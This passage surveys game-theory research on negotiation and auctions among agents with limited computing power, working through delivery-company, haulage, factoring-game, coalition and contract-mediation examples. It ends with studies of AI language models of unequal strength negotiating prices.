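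The last use is harder if the software makes random swaps, because A's run on B's deliveries may turn out differently from B's own. In their 2002 paper, Larson and Sandholm let an agent *emulate* a program by choosing the random numbers itself and going back to try others. The agent can then see the range of results its opponent might have, but it can't use an emulated plan to run its trucks.

In a *deliberation equilibrium*, neither company can expect to gain by changing what it computes, offers or accepts, given the other's strategy. Larson and Sandholm also require each strategy to be best from every point the game might reach, given the company's beliefs about what the other has done so far. Those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies the companies follow. Game theorists call this a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*.

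*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) brings an agent's limits into game theory in another way. It proposes *restricted equilibria*, which are stable outcomes among the strategies that remain after some are removed from an agent's list. A deliberation equilibrium instead adds every possible way of using the computers to the usual list.

### When the companies know who will make the offer

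In the simplest case, both companies know that A will make the offer. B then has a *dominant* strategy, one at least as good as any other whatever A does. That strategy is to work only on B's own routes and accept any offer that at least matches what those routes earn.

A can't see what B computes, so A's offer can't depend on it. If A offers $x$ and B's own routes earn $f$, B gets the larger of $x$ and $f$. B can raise $f$ over the weekend only by working on its own routes.

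If the deal goes through, B will never drive the routes that its computers spent the weekend working out. B might have found a better joint plan by searching for one too, but only the proposer's plan counts in this model, so B would gain nothing from the search.

What A should do is easiest to see with *deterministic* performance profiles, which tell both companies in advance exactly how good each plan will be after any amount of computing. A knows that B will reach 30, so A will offer exactly 30 if it wants a deal. Suppose A spends $t$ steps on the joint plan and the other $T-t$ on its own routes. It then earns

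$$\max\{V_{\text{joint}}(t)-30,\;V_{\text{own}}(T-t)\},$$

where $V_{\text{joint}}$ and $V_{\text{own}}$ are the values of the two plans after that much computing. A will use only one of the plans, so any time it spent on the other was wasted. It should put the whole weekend into one problem.

If a weekend's work gives a joint plan worth 85, A can offer the other company 30 and keep $85-30=55$, which is more than the 40 it can earn alone. A therefore works only on the joint plan and makes that offer. If the joint plan would be worth only 65, a deal would leave A with 35, so A works on its own routes instead and makes no acceptable offer. The companies then earn 70 separately. The theoretical surplus of 50 has no effect on what either company does.

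Reversing the roles changes how the companies divide the gains:

| Joint plan the proposer can reach | Proposer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | A | 55 | 30 |
| 85 | B | 40 | 45 |
| 65 | A or B | 40 | 30 |

When the joint plan is worth 85, the right to propose is worth 15 to either company, the whole attainable surplus. If the companies' software differs, who proposes can also determine whether they make a deal. Suppose a weekend's work would give A a joint plan worth 65 and B one worth 105. If A proposes, the companies stay separate and earn a total of 70. If B proposes, B offers A 40 and keeps 65.

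When the deadline is uncertain, it can make sense for A to divide its time between its own routes and the joint plan. Suppose the trucks may have to leave after one step or after three, with equal probability. One step of work raises the value of A's own routes from 36 to 40. One, two and three steps of work on the joint plan give plans worth 65, 85 and 88. B's routes are worth 30 from the first step on.

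If A works only on the joint plan, it earns 36 if the deadline comes early and 58 if it comes late, an average of 47. A earns the 36 by refusing a deal that would leave it with 35. If A spends the first step on its own routes and the rest on the joint plan, it earns 40 if the deadline comes early and 55 if it comes late, an average of 47.5. The first step protects A against an early deadline, a precaution it wouldn't take if it knew when the deadline would come.

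### When the results are uncertain

Real software produces plans of unpredictable value. B should still work only on its own routes, since the argument for that didn't depend on B's performance profile. But A no longer knows what B's fallback will be, so it has to balance a lower payment against a higher risk of refusal. If A has a joint plan worth $V$ and its own routes earn $F$, an offer of $x$ gives it on average

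$$P(x)\,(V-x)+\big(1-P(x)\big)\,F,$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that B's fallback is $x$ or less.

Suppose B's routes will turn out to be worth 25 or 35, with equal probability. A has a joint plan worth 85 and can fall back on last week's routes, worth 36. If A offers 35, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 25, it earns 60 half the time and 36 the other half, an average of 48, so A should offer 35.

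If the joint plan is worth 75, A does better with the lower offer, which gives it 43 on average, than with the higher one, which gives it 40. B then refuses whenever its own routes are worth 35, and the companies get $36+35=71$ in total instead of 75. A deal can therefore fail even when somebody has already found a plan that would benefit both sides.

A can also use its computers to find out about B. Suppose A has one step left on Sunday night. It could use that step to raise the joint plan from 85 to 88, which would leave it 53 after offering 35. Or it could work on B's routes to learn whether B is having a good week, then offer exactly the 25 or 35 required and keep an average of 55.

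So A should work on B's problem, even though this doesn't improve any plan that anybody will use. The total the companies share is 3 lower than it could have been. B also loses the advantage of A's ignorance, so its average payment falls from 35 to 30.

Larson and Sandholm find A's complete strategy using *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the deadline. They first list every combination of results that A could have on Monday morning and find the best offer for each. They then move back one step. For every combination that A could have at that point, they compare working on each of the three problems, averaging over the possible results of the next step, and keep the best choice. They repeat this until they reach Friday evening. The resulting policy specifies what A should compute after any series of results. A may switch between problems several times as the results come in.

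They prove that this finds an equilibrium strategy. Their upper limit on its running time is $B^{T^2}$, where $B$ is the product of the largest number of branches at any node in each of the three trees. With two branches per node and ten steps, the limit is $8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

That is far too pessimistic. There are 66 ways to divide ten steps among three problems, and each leads to at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of results, so A could be in at most 67,584 positions at the deadline. An ordinary computer can easily handle that many. But this bound still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at 50 steps it is about $1.5\times10^{18}$.

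### When nobody knows who will make the offer

If chance decides on Monday who makes the offer, B no longer has a dominant strategy, because it might need a joint plan of its own. Larson and Sandholm state that there may then be no equilibrium in *pure* strategies, meaning strategies without random choices. The claim is correct, but their printed example does not support it, because its conditions can hold only as exact equalities, and a pure equilibrium then exists. The delivery companies' figures give an example that works.

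Suppose A will make the offer with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, and each has time to work on only one problem. Either company can find a joint plan worth 85, and the results are certain. A should always work on the joint plan, because it can then average at least 50.25 by offering B 30 when it proposes and using last week's routes when it doesn't. If A works on its own routes, it earns 40.

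B's choice goes round in a circle:

1. If A expects B to work on its own routes, A will offer 30. B would get that 30 even if it secretly worked on the joint plan, and it would have a plan ready in case it was chosen to propose. This earns B 34.75 on average, which is better than 30.
2. If A expects B to work on the joint plan, A will offer only 22. B then averages 28.75, so it would do better to work on its own routes, refuse the 22 and earn 30.

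B prefers to do the opposite of what A expects, so in equilibrium both companies have to be unpredictable. B works on its own routes in about 30 per cent of weeks. A offers 30 in about 21 per cent of weeks and 22 in the rest. The companies fail to agree in a quarter of all weeks, when they earn 66 between them instead of 85.

When B secretly works on the joint plan, it is bluffing, because it relies on A paying for a fallback that B doesn't have. B couldn't bluff if A could watch its computers. It would then work on its own routes every week, since doing so openly would earn it 30, compared with 28.75 for working openly on the joint plan. A would no longer have to guess what B had worked on, and would offer 30 whenever it proposed. The companies would fail to agree only when B proposed, but this would still happen in a quarter of weeks, so ending the secrecy would not produce more deals.

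### Why nobody makes an offer before the deadline

Companies that negotiate over a weekend can talk before Monday. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard *alternating-offers* model, published in 1982, the parties take turns making proposals until one accepts. Both know from the start what they are dividing, and delay makes it smaller, so they have no reason to wait.

Larson and Sandholm adapted this model in 2002 to parties who are still working out what they are dividing. In every round, each company computes for one step, and then the company whose turn it is to propose either makes an offer or stays silent. If the other company accepts an offer, they run the joint plan that the proposer has at that moment, and the game ends. Otherwise, they switch roles and compute for another step.

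This gives the companies a huge number of possible strategies, but the outcome is the same as with a single offer. In equilibrium, neither company proposes anything until the deadline, and then whoever has the last turn makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

One reason is that the joint plan is still improving. With deterministic profiles, A knows that it can keep 55 on Monday and B knows that it can get 30, so they won't both accept a deal unless it earns at least 85. If the joint plan is worth only 75 on Saturday, no division of it will satisfy both.

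When results are uncertain, an early offer also reveals information. In the case where B's routes are worth 25 or 35, A doesn't know which and will offer 35 on Monday. Suppose the routes are worth 25 and B proposes a deal on Sunday that would leave it with 28. A can infer that B's fallback is at most 28, and therefore that it is 25. A refuses and offers 25 on Monday, which is 10 less than B would have been offered if it had waited.

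Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, had already found that bargainers similarly stay silent when they need no computation but keep their deadlines secret. An agent whose offer is accepted learns that it offered too much, since it could have done better by waiting for the other side's deadline. In most cases, neither impatience nor dislike of risk changed what an agent earned.

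The companies may agree early if further computing can't improve any of the three plans. For example, if all the software has finished by Sunday noon, waiting until Monday has no benefit, and in the model the companies can make a deal at either time.

If the order of turns is fixed, the number of rounds determines who proposes last. If A makes the first offer, it also makes the last one when the number of rounds is odd. With a joint plan worth 85, adding one more round to such a negotiation would move 15 from A to B, even if no plan improved in that round.

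The companies may also have different deadlines. They have to agree by the earlier one, because a joint plan needs both fleets, but the company with more time can keep improving its own routes afterwards. Suppose A's trucks leave on Monday and B's on Tuesday, and the extra day would raise the value of B's own routes from 30 to 38. A, as the proposer, then has to offer B 38 and keeps 47. If the extra day raised that value to 46, A would keep only 39 and would prefer to work alone.

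A later deadline therefore helps B only by improving its fallback. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, the agent that can wait longest has the advantage, but here it may matter more whose turn it is to propose when the first deadline arrives. Larson and Sandholm find that both companies still say nothing until the first deadline if each knows only the probabilities of the other's possible deadlines.

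Absentmindedness can also delay agreement. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies a buyer or seller who loses track of how close the deadline is. With perfect memory, the responder would accept the first offer, knowing that later ones would be no better. An absentminded responder may reject even the last offer because it doesn't realise that no more are coming. The parties in that model know what a deal is worth all along, so the delay achieves nothing, whereas the delivery companies' delay gives them a better plan.

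The silence also depends on a restrictive rule that accepting an offer fixes the plan and stops the computing. Under it, the companies couldn't agree on Friday to run whatever plan company A had by Monday. If they could, the plan's growing value would no longer be a reason to wait.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Larson and Sandholm assume that both companies know all the performance profiles, know that the other knows them, and so on. They argue that this is roughly true of firms that have solved the same kind of problem for years, because their programs will have improved through the same experiments and publications. The assumption may be reasonable for companies that buy the same routing software, but it is less reasonable for competitors that write their own and keep its performance secret.

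Even slightly underestimating the other side can be expensive. Suppose A expects B to reach 30 on its own, but B has better software than A thought and reaches 34. A works on the joint plan all weekend and offers 30. B refuses, and A has only last week's routes to fall back on. The companies earn $36+34=70$ instead of 85. If A instead offers 34 when 30 would have been enough, it loses only 4. So an uncertain proposer should usually offer somewhat more than its best guess. The receiver doesn't have this problem, because its best strategy doesn't depend on what it knows about A.

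A second problem is that the companies have to calculate the equilibrium itself, which can take a great deal of computing. The model includes every step that A spends on routes but not the steps needed to decide which routes to work on. In the alternating-offers version, each company would also have to revise its beliefs after every offer and silence.

Larson and Sandholm accept that this could be too much for a limited agent, but reply that the agent can do the work in advance. Since the long negotiation has the same outcome as a single offer, A can use the simpler dynamic program to prepare a complete policy offline, before it knows next week's deliveries. Over the weekend it only has to look up what to do next.

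This is a good reply for companies that negotiate every week, since they can reuse one calculation many times, but it doesn't cover every version of the model. When deadlines are private, each company's best strategy depends on the other's, and Larson and Sandholm say the equilibrium is hard to find.

Larson and Sandholm's later paper, *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions* (2004), shows how quickly the calculation grows. They used a program called Gambit to find all the equilibria between two bidders with performance profile trees for routing or scheduling. Gambit could handle only trees with two steps of computing and very coarsely rounded solution quality, whereas their routing tree for a single agent had 1,943 steps.

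The third questionable assumption is that computing is free until the deadline. If B has to pay for it, working on its own routes may no longer be its best strategy, even when A is certain to propose. Suppose raising the value of B's routes from 22 to 30 costs 3. If A is going to offer 30 anyway, B should save the money. But if A expects B to save the money, A will offer 22, and B would do better to pay the 3, refuse the offer and keep 27. So neither company can be predictable, just as when chance chose the proposer.

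### Bidders who study their rivals

The cost of computing has been easier to study in auctions. A haulier bidding for a contract, for example, first has to work out how well the new deliveries would fit its existing routes. In a *Vickrey auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that knows what the contract is worth to it can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others bid.

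Larson and Sandholm (2001), in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, studied bidders who must compute what an item is worth to them. In a Vickrey auction, bidders work only on their own valuations if computing is free until a deadline, but they may work on a rival's if each step costs money.

Suppose a contract is worth 90 or 10 to B, with equal probability, and finding out which would cost 5. To A it is worth 100 with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2. A will know its own value when it bids, and B can discover A's value for 1. B has three options:

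- It can bid its average value of 50 without computing anything, which gains nothing on average.
- It can work on its own valuation first. It then has one chance in ten of winning a contract worth 90 for 50, so it gains 4 on average but has paid 5.
- It can work on A's valuation first. Four times out of five it finds that it can't win profitably and stops. Otherwise it pays 5 to learn its own value. This gains 2 on average.

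B should therefore study its rival before it studies the contract. Larson and Sandholm show that the same can happen in an *English auction*, where bidders openly raise the price. This is more surprising, because bidders can learn something about their rivals' values from the bids without computing anything.

The example depends on B's own valuation costing more to compute than A's. If both cost 1, B would gain 3 by starting with its own and 2.8 by starting with A's. Similarly, in their 2004 experiments with scheduling auctions, Larson and Sandholm found no equilibrium in which a bidder worked on its rival's problem when each bidder's cost per step was the same for both problems. Such equilibria did occur once there was enough asymmetry between the bidders. However, the bidders had only two steps of computing, which left little room for complicated behavior.

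*Miscomputing Ratio* (Larson and Sandholm, 2003) compares what bidders earn when each chooses its own computations with what they would earn if a controller chose for all of them. Suppose two bidders compute until the contract is worth 100 to one and 99 to the other. The winner pays 99 and gains 1. A controller would have told the second bidder not to compute, so the first would have paid nothing and gained 100. By this measure, which counts only the bidders' gains, the loss from selfish computing can be arbitrarily large.

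But in this example the missing 99 goes to the seller, so the only waste is the second bidder's computing time. Larson and Sandholm find that if the seller's revenue counts too, deadlines alone can produce the best total outcome. By contrast, the 3 that the delivery companies lost when A studied B's routes was a real loss, since nobody received it.

A designer who wants rules under which nobody wants to study a rival would usually start from the *revelation principle*, the theorem that if any set of rules achieves some result, the designer can also achieve it by asking people to report their preferences and making honesty their best policy. The principle helps little here because, as Larson and Sandholm explain in *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, bidders who haven't computed their preferences would have to give the auctioneer their software, performance profiles and data, and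 the auctioneer would have to do all the computing.

In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm (2005) look for auction rules that meet three conditions. The auctioneer doesn't solve the bidders' problems for them, no bidder gains by working on a rival's valuation, and no bidder gains by making rivals believe something that rules out its true value. Picking the winner at random meets all three, but only because it ignores the bids. Larson and Sandholm argue that no rules under which the participants' actions affect the outcome can meet all three in every case. The paper gives only the main steps of the proof.

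In the haulage example, B wants to know A's value before paying 5 to learn its own. If the rules keep A's value secret, B will pay 1 to find it out. If the rules let A announce its value first, A has a reason to lie. Suppose the contract is worth 50 to A. If A says so, B computes its own value. Half the time B wins, and half the time A wins and pays 10, so A gains 20 on average. If A claims 100, B drops out, and A gets the contract for nothing and gains 50.

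Larson and Sandholm suggest relaxing the first condition slightly. An auctioneer that knew the bidders' performance profiles and computing costs, but didn't solve their problems, could tell each bidder when to compute and when to wait. They also consider letting participants with low computing costs do the computing for everyone else. The rules would then have to give those participants a reason to compute and to report the results honestly.

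## How limited computing power changes who gains

The two delivery companies face similar problems, but in other negotiations one side sets a problem that the other has to solve, and setting it takes far less computing than solving it. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with a *factoring game* in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. Player 1 sends player 2 a large number. If player 2 finds its prime factors, player 1 pays player 2 one unit. Otherwise, player 2 pays player 1 one unit.

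In classical game theory, player 2 always wins, because a logically omniscient player knows the factors. In practice, player 1 should win, since a computer can instantly pick a random number with thousands of digits but can't factor it in any reasonable time.

### When better play costs money

Ben-Sasson and colleagues bring the theory closer to practice by subtracting the cost of each player's strategy from its winnings. In one of their examples, two players prepare for a computer chess match with a prize of 100,000 dollars. Each can buy program A for 10,000 dollars or a better program, B, for 50,000. The table shows White's chance of winning and what each player can expect to keep, in thousands of dollars:

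| White buys | Black buys | White wins | White keeps | Black keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55% | 45 | 35 |
| A | B | 13% | 3 | 37 |
| B | A | 93% | 43 | −3 |
| B | B | 51% | 1 | −1 |

White wins more often than Black when both use the same program. If only one player has the better program, B, that player wins 93 per cent of the time as White and 87 per cent as Black. But buying B instead of A adds 38 percentage points to White's chances and 42 to Black's, whichever program the other player uses. Those gains are worth 38,000 dollars to White and 42,000 to Black, and B costs 40,000 more than A, so White buys A and Black buys B. Black can then expect to keep 37,000 dollars, and White 3,000.

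The favoured player earns less because it already does well with the program that needs less computing and has slightly less to gain from the one that needs more. Similarly, if company A's routing software has stopped finding better plans by Saturday but B's has not, B may be the only one willing to pay for another day of computing.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that strategy costs leave much of the classical theory intact when two players divide a fixed prize. They imagine that each player pays its costs to the other player instead of to a supplier. A player can't influence the payment it receives, so its best choices don't change, and the players' total is fixed again. In the chess match, White can buy A and guarantee itself 53,000 dollars minus whatever Black spends. Simple methods of learning from repeated play still lead to an equilibrium. But the proof doesn't carry over to most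 negotiations, where the total isn't fixed because the parties lose the surplus if they fail to agree.

### A faster computer works like patience

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) made the outcome of the factoring game depend on how hard factoring is. In their version, Alice chooses the number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, but a player who computes for $t$ steps keeps only a fraction $(1-\delta)^t$ of that payoff, where $\delta$ is small and can differ between the players.

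Economists use the same formula for impatience, but here $\delta$ also depends on the player's computer. Suppose two equally impatient players each lose half their remaining payoff every second. The first player's computer performs a million operations a second, and the second player's performs a trillion. A calculation of a billion steps takes the first player about 17 minutes, by which time its payoff is practically zero. The same calculation takes the second player a thousandth of a second and reduces its payoff by less than 0.1 per cent. The second player therefore behaves as if it were far more patient.

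Suppose Alice loses a millionth of her payoff with each step and Bob loses a trillionth. Alice can write down a random number with 50,000 binary digits in about 50,000 steps and keep 95 per cent of her payoff. Bob can give up at once and take 1. To do better, he would have to factor the number in fewer than about 700 billion steps, and no known method is nearly that fast. Alice therefore gets 1.9 and Bob gets 1, even though Bob's computer is a million times faster.

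Fortnow and Santhanam prove a general result for the case where Alice's and Bob's computers both keep getting faster, with Bob's computing power growing as some fixed power of Alice's, such as its square. They look for a *uniform equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that, in the limit where computing time becomes negligible, neither player could gain by switching to another fixed program.

- If factoring is easy on average for every kind of number that Alice can generate quickly, and Bob's computer is fast enough relative to hers, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every uniform equilibrium.
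- If factoring is hard on average for some kind of number that she can generate quickly, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1.

In the proof of the second part, Alice picks a number that is hard to factor and just short enough that writing it down barely reduces her payoff. If some program earned Bob noticeably more than 1, it would have to factor a good share of these numbers before his payoff ran out. Bob's time is limited to roughly a fixed power of the number's length, so the program would be a polynomial-time factoring method, which contradicts the assumption. The argument therefore depends on how hard the numbers Alice can choose are to factor on average. A few extremely hard numbers would not help her unless she could find them.

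Even if factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins. He commits to factoring whatever he receives, however long it takes, and Alice sends him the number 2. This equilibrium relies on an empty threat, because Bob would lose nearly everything by carrying it out on a large number. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice can avoid this outcome because she moves first. They leave open how to define an equilibrium that rules out such threats in their model.

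Bob could also win with a table, like those for chess endgames, that lists the factors of every number Alice might send. But the table would grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so he could never build one for numbers this long.

A negotiator can put itself in Alice's position by offering terms that are easy to write but hard to evaluate, as the bank did when it hid its bad loans in a few pools. Unlike Bob, who had to play, a buyer can usually refuse. If buyers refuse whatever they can't evaluate, their limited computing power hurts honest sellers too.

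Both sides can lose when each tries to out-compute the other. Fortnow and Santhanam describe a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins the prize. If computing time doesn't reduce the payoffs, the game has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. Once time reduces the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the prize is worth nothing to either.

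### Which groups form

The two delivery companies could also invite other companies to join them. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) describe forming such a coalition as three linked activities: choosing the groups, solving each group's joint problem and dividing the value of the solution. When computing costs money, it isn't worth solving the joint problem optimally. *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1997) therefore balances the quality of a group's solution against the cost of finding it.

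If computing is free, a larger group never has to do worse than the smaller groups that combine to form it, because it can always use their separate plans. But if the larger problem takes much more computing, the extra computing can cost more than the group gains by pooling. In an earlier conference paper, *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Sandholm and Lesser (1995) found that both the best grouping and its stability depend heavily on the price of computing and on the agents' performance profiles. They also ran vehicle routing experiments with real data.

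A made-up example shows how this can happen. Three companies each earn 30 alone. Any two earn 75 by pooling, and all three earn 120. Planning takes 1 unit of computing for one company, 4 for two and 16 for three. The table gives the total that the three companies earn after paying for computing:

| Price per unit | All three pool | Two pool, one stays out | Nobody pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 102.5 | 88.5 |
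| 1 | 104 | 100 | 87 |
| 2 | 88 | 95 | 84 |
| 10 | −40 | 55 | 60 |

At a price of 0.5, all three companies should pool. An even split is stable because any two companies receive about 74.7 between them and would earn only 73 if they left together.

At a price of 1, pooling all three companies still gives the highest total, 104, but no division of it is stable. Any two companies could leave and earn 71 together. However the three divide the 104, some pair receives at most 69.3, so that pair would gain by leaving.

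At a price of 2, the best arrangement is for two companies to work together and earn 67 while the third works alone and earns 28. If the partners split evenly, each gets 33.5. The third company can offer one of them 35 to switch partners and keep 32 for itself. The abandoned partner can then make a similar offer, so the companies never settle. They reach a stable arrangement again only when computing is very expensive, as in the last row, and they all work separately.

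Cheaper computing doesn't always make agreement easier. If the price of computing fell from 10 to 2, the companies could earn 35 more in total, but at least one of them would always have a reason to break up the arrangement.

### Charging for complicated strategies

A negotiating strategy can also be hard to carry out because it is complicated, even if no single calculation takes long. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, trace one way of modelling this to a 1986 paper by Ariel Rubinstein. In his model, each player chooses a *finite automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and is penalized for choosing one with more states. In bargaining, a machine needs extra states to remember past offers and to punish a party that made the wrong one.

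Such punishments are why some bargaining games have a huge number of equilibria. Suppose three companies take turns to propose how to divide 15, all three must agree, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent. Even a division that gives everything to one company can be an equilibrium. If A proposes anything else, it must offer one of the others 7.5 or less. That company refuses because the players will reward it with the whole amount in the next round, which is worth 13.5 today. A therefore gains nothing by proposing a fairer division. The players can use the same kind of threat to enforce this reward.

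Kalyan Chatterjee and Hamid Sabourian studied this game in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (2000). Their players care first about their share, and choose the simpler strategy when two earn the same. A threat that a player never carries out takes up memory and earns nothing, so the player drops it.

That alone doesn't remove the extra equilibria, because always insisting on the same share is also a very simple strategy. If all three players insist on shares that add up to 15, none can gain by changing. Chatterjee and Sabourian therefore add a small chance of mistakes, so a stubborn player will sometimes have to turn down a reasonable offer and lose by it. In the only equilibrium left, nobody's behaviour depends on past offers. In the example, the first company to propose gets about 5.5, the second 5.0 and the third 4.5.

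Ken Binmore, Michele Piccione and Larry Samuelson reached a similar result for two players in *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games* (1998). They model populations of bargaining machines in which successful machines spread, and simpler ones spread if they earn the same. In a stable population, the players agree immediately, and neither would wait a round to swap shares with the other. If each round of delay reduces the surplus's value by 10 per cent, each player gets between 47.4 and 52.6 per cent of it. For the delivery companies' attainable surplus of 15, that is between 7.1 and 7.9. The less value is lost to delay, the closer the shares must be to an even split.

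In both models, the penalty for complexity is too small to affect what anyone earns, but it rules out outcomes that depend on elaborate threats. A party that relies on such threats therefore loses its advantage. But the penalty applies only to carrying out a strategy, not to finding it or working out what the proposal is worth.

Halpern and Pass allow more general costs, such as a program's running time on a particular input. Under some of these costs, some games have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that choosing at random costs more than always playing rock. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a player would always play rock to avoid the extra cost. The opponent would then switch to paper, the player to scissors, and so on without end.

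### Contracts with a hundred clauses

The delivery companies search for a plan separately from their negotiations. When a contract has many interdependent clauses, the parties can instead search for a good contract by negotiating. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulates this with two computer programs negotiating a contract of 100 optional clauses, which allows $2^{100}$ possible contracts, or about $10^{30}$. For each program, every pair of clauses had a random value between −1 and +1, and a contract was worth the sum of the values of all the pairs it contained.

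Klein and colleagues compared two kinds of negotiating program. In each negotiation, a mediator started with a random draft and repeatedly proposed adding or removing one clause. Two programs voted on each change, and the mediator kept it if both accepted. A *hill-climber* accepts a change only if the new draft is better for it. An *annealer* also accepts some drafts that are worse for it, with probability $e^{-\Delta U/T}$, where $\Delta U$ is the loss and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls over time. An annealer accepts a loss of 1 about 61 per cent of the time when $T$ is 2, and less than 1 per cent of the time when $T$ is 0.2.

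The annealer's method is standard in optimisation, where a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at the first solution that no small change improves. Two hill-climbers get stuck even sooner, since each change has to benefit both. The table gives each negotiator's result and their joint result as percentages of the best possible:

| Negotiators | First | Second | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
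| Two hill-climbers | 73 | 74 | 86 |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 99 | 51 | 86 |
| Two annealers | 84 | 84 | 98 |

Two annealers each do better than two hill-climbers. But a hill-climber does very well against an annealer, because the annealer accepts nearly anything at first and lets the hill-climber pull the draft towards the outcome it prefers. A negotiator therefore does better as a hill-climber whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two self-interested negotiators both choose hill-climbing and end up with the worst joint result.

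An annealer could protect itself by switching to hill-climbing when it finds that the other side is a hill-climber. A hill-climber accepts fewer proposals, but the difference becomes clear only after several hundred have been made. By then it is largely too late, because 40 to 60 per cent of the final joint value is settled after the first 100. Switching reduced the annealer's loss but did not eliminate it.

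Klein and colleagues solved the problem by having the mediator take the risks, sometimes keeping a draft that the negotiators rejected. The negotiators remain hill-climbers, but they mark each vote as strong or weak. When they voted honestly, they reached about 99 per cent of the best joint result. However, a negotiator that called all its votes strong got 93 per cent of its own best result, while an honest one negotiating with it got 66 per cent.

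A second rule removed the incentive to exaggerate. The mediator counted how often it sided with each negotiator over the other's objection, and never let the counts differ by more than three. An exaggerator then used up its wins on changes that mattered little to it. It got 78 per cent of its best result and the honest negotiator got 81, while two honest negotiators got 84 each.

These results come from programs with random preferences, so they show what can happen but don't measure how people behave. Annealing takes about 800 proposals, compared with 100 for hill-climbing. A company that needed a contract quickly, or didn't want to reveal its preferences through hundreds of votes, might reasonably accept the worse contract from hill-climbing.

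### When a contract splits into parts

In those simulations, every clause could affect the value of every other, but many real contracts have fewer such links. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, Robu and Klein (2025) draw a contract as a network, with a point for each clause and a line between any two clauses that affect each other's value. If removing a few points splits the network into separate parts, the negotiators can fix those few clauses and find the best version of each part independently.

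Suppose a contract has 21 yes-or-no clauses, and one of them connects two groups of ten. Checking every contract would take $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, evaluations. A mediator who fixes the connecting clause can search each group separately, with $2^{10}$ evaluations per group. Doing this for both settings of the connecting clause takes only 4,096 evaluations.

Robu and Klein tested networks with 50 clauses and 50 connections, for which a complete search would take about $10^{15}$ evaluations. Their method needed about 61,000 evaluations when a few clauses had most of the connections, and 807,000 when the connections were completely random. The first pattern is common in real networks, but it is less certain that it is common in contracts. If nearly every clause affects every other, the method is hardly better than a complete search.

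The method finds the contract with the highest total value to the parties. A mediator using it has to ask them thousands of questions, which programs can answer but people can't. The parties also need a reason to answer honestly, since false answers can change which contract looks best.

A joint problem can be hard even when each party's own problem is tiny. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies several clients who hire the same contractor, such as hospitals that share an ambulance service. The clients can see the results but not how hard the contractor works, and they can pay more for good results.

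Suppose careful work costs the ambulance service 3 per hospital and raises the chance of good results from 50 to 80 per cent. A hospital acting alone has to offer a bonus of 10 for good results, because a 30-point increase in the chance of receiving 10 is worth 3, which just covers the cost. Two hospitals together pay 16 on average, and the service makes a profit of 10. If the hospitals share their results and pay only when both are good, a total bonus of about 15.4 is enough. They then pay 9.8 on average, and the service's profit falls to 3.8.

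Bhaskar and colleagues prove that finding the best joint contract is NP-hard as the number of clients grows, even when the contractor has only three possible actions for each client and each client sees only three possible results. The best contract can be as simple as a payment for one combination of results, but that combination is hard to find. If the clients can't find it and keep their separate contracts, the contractor keeps the higher profit and so benefits from their limited computing power.

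The problem is easier if the clients are identical, because it can then be solved in time polynomial in the number of clients, although the exponent grows quickly with the number of actions and results. With many identical clients, a simple contract gets them nearly all the value that the contractor's work creates. But the clients in this model share everything and try only to maximise their total. Bargaining over who pays what would be a further problem.

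### Language models of unequal strength

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI language models of different strengths negotiate with each other over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The researchers gave the seller its costs and the buyer a budget, and allowed each pair up to 30 rounds.

The comparison covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing examined. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1 per cent. With weaker models as buyers, the discounts were 3.0 to 5.1 per cent, and total payments rose by 1 to 2 per cent. With weaker models as sellers, discounts rose to between 11 and 17 per cent, and the sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The payment figures depend mostly on the most expensive items, such as houses.

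A higher price per deal did not always mean more profit. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin on its sales but closed few of them. GPT-3.5 closed many at very thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin against the number of deals and made about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Zhu and colleagues included buyer budgets below the seller's cost, so the seller was right to refuse some of the deals it didn't close.

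Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. In two of four parallel versions, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12.

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this difference was not statistically significant. The participants did not seem to notice which model had got them worse results, and they rated deals by both models as equally fair.

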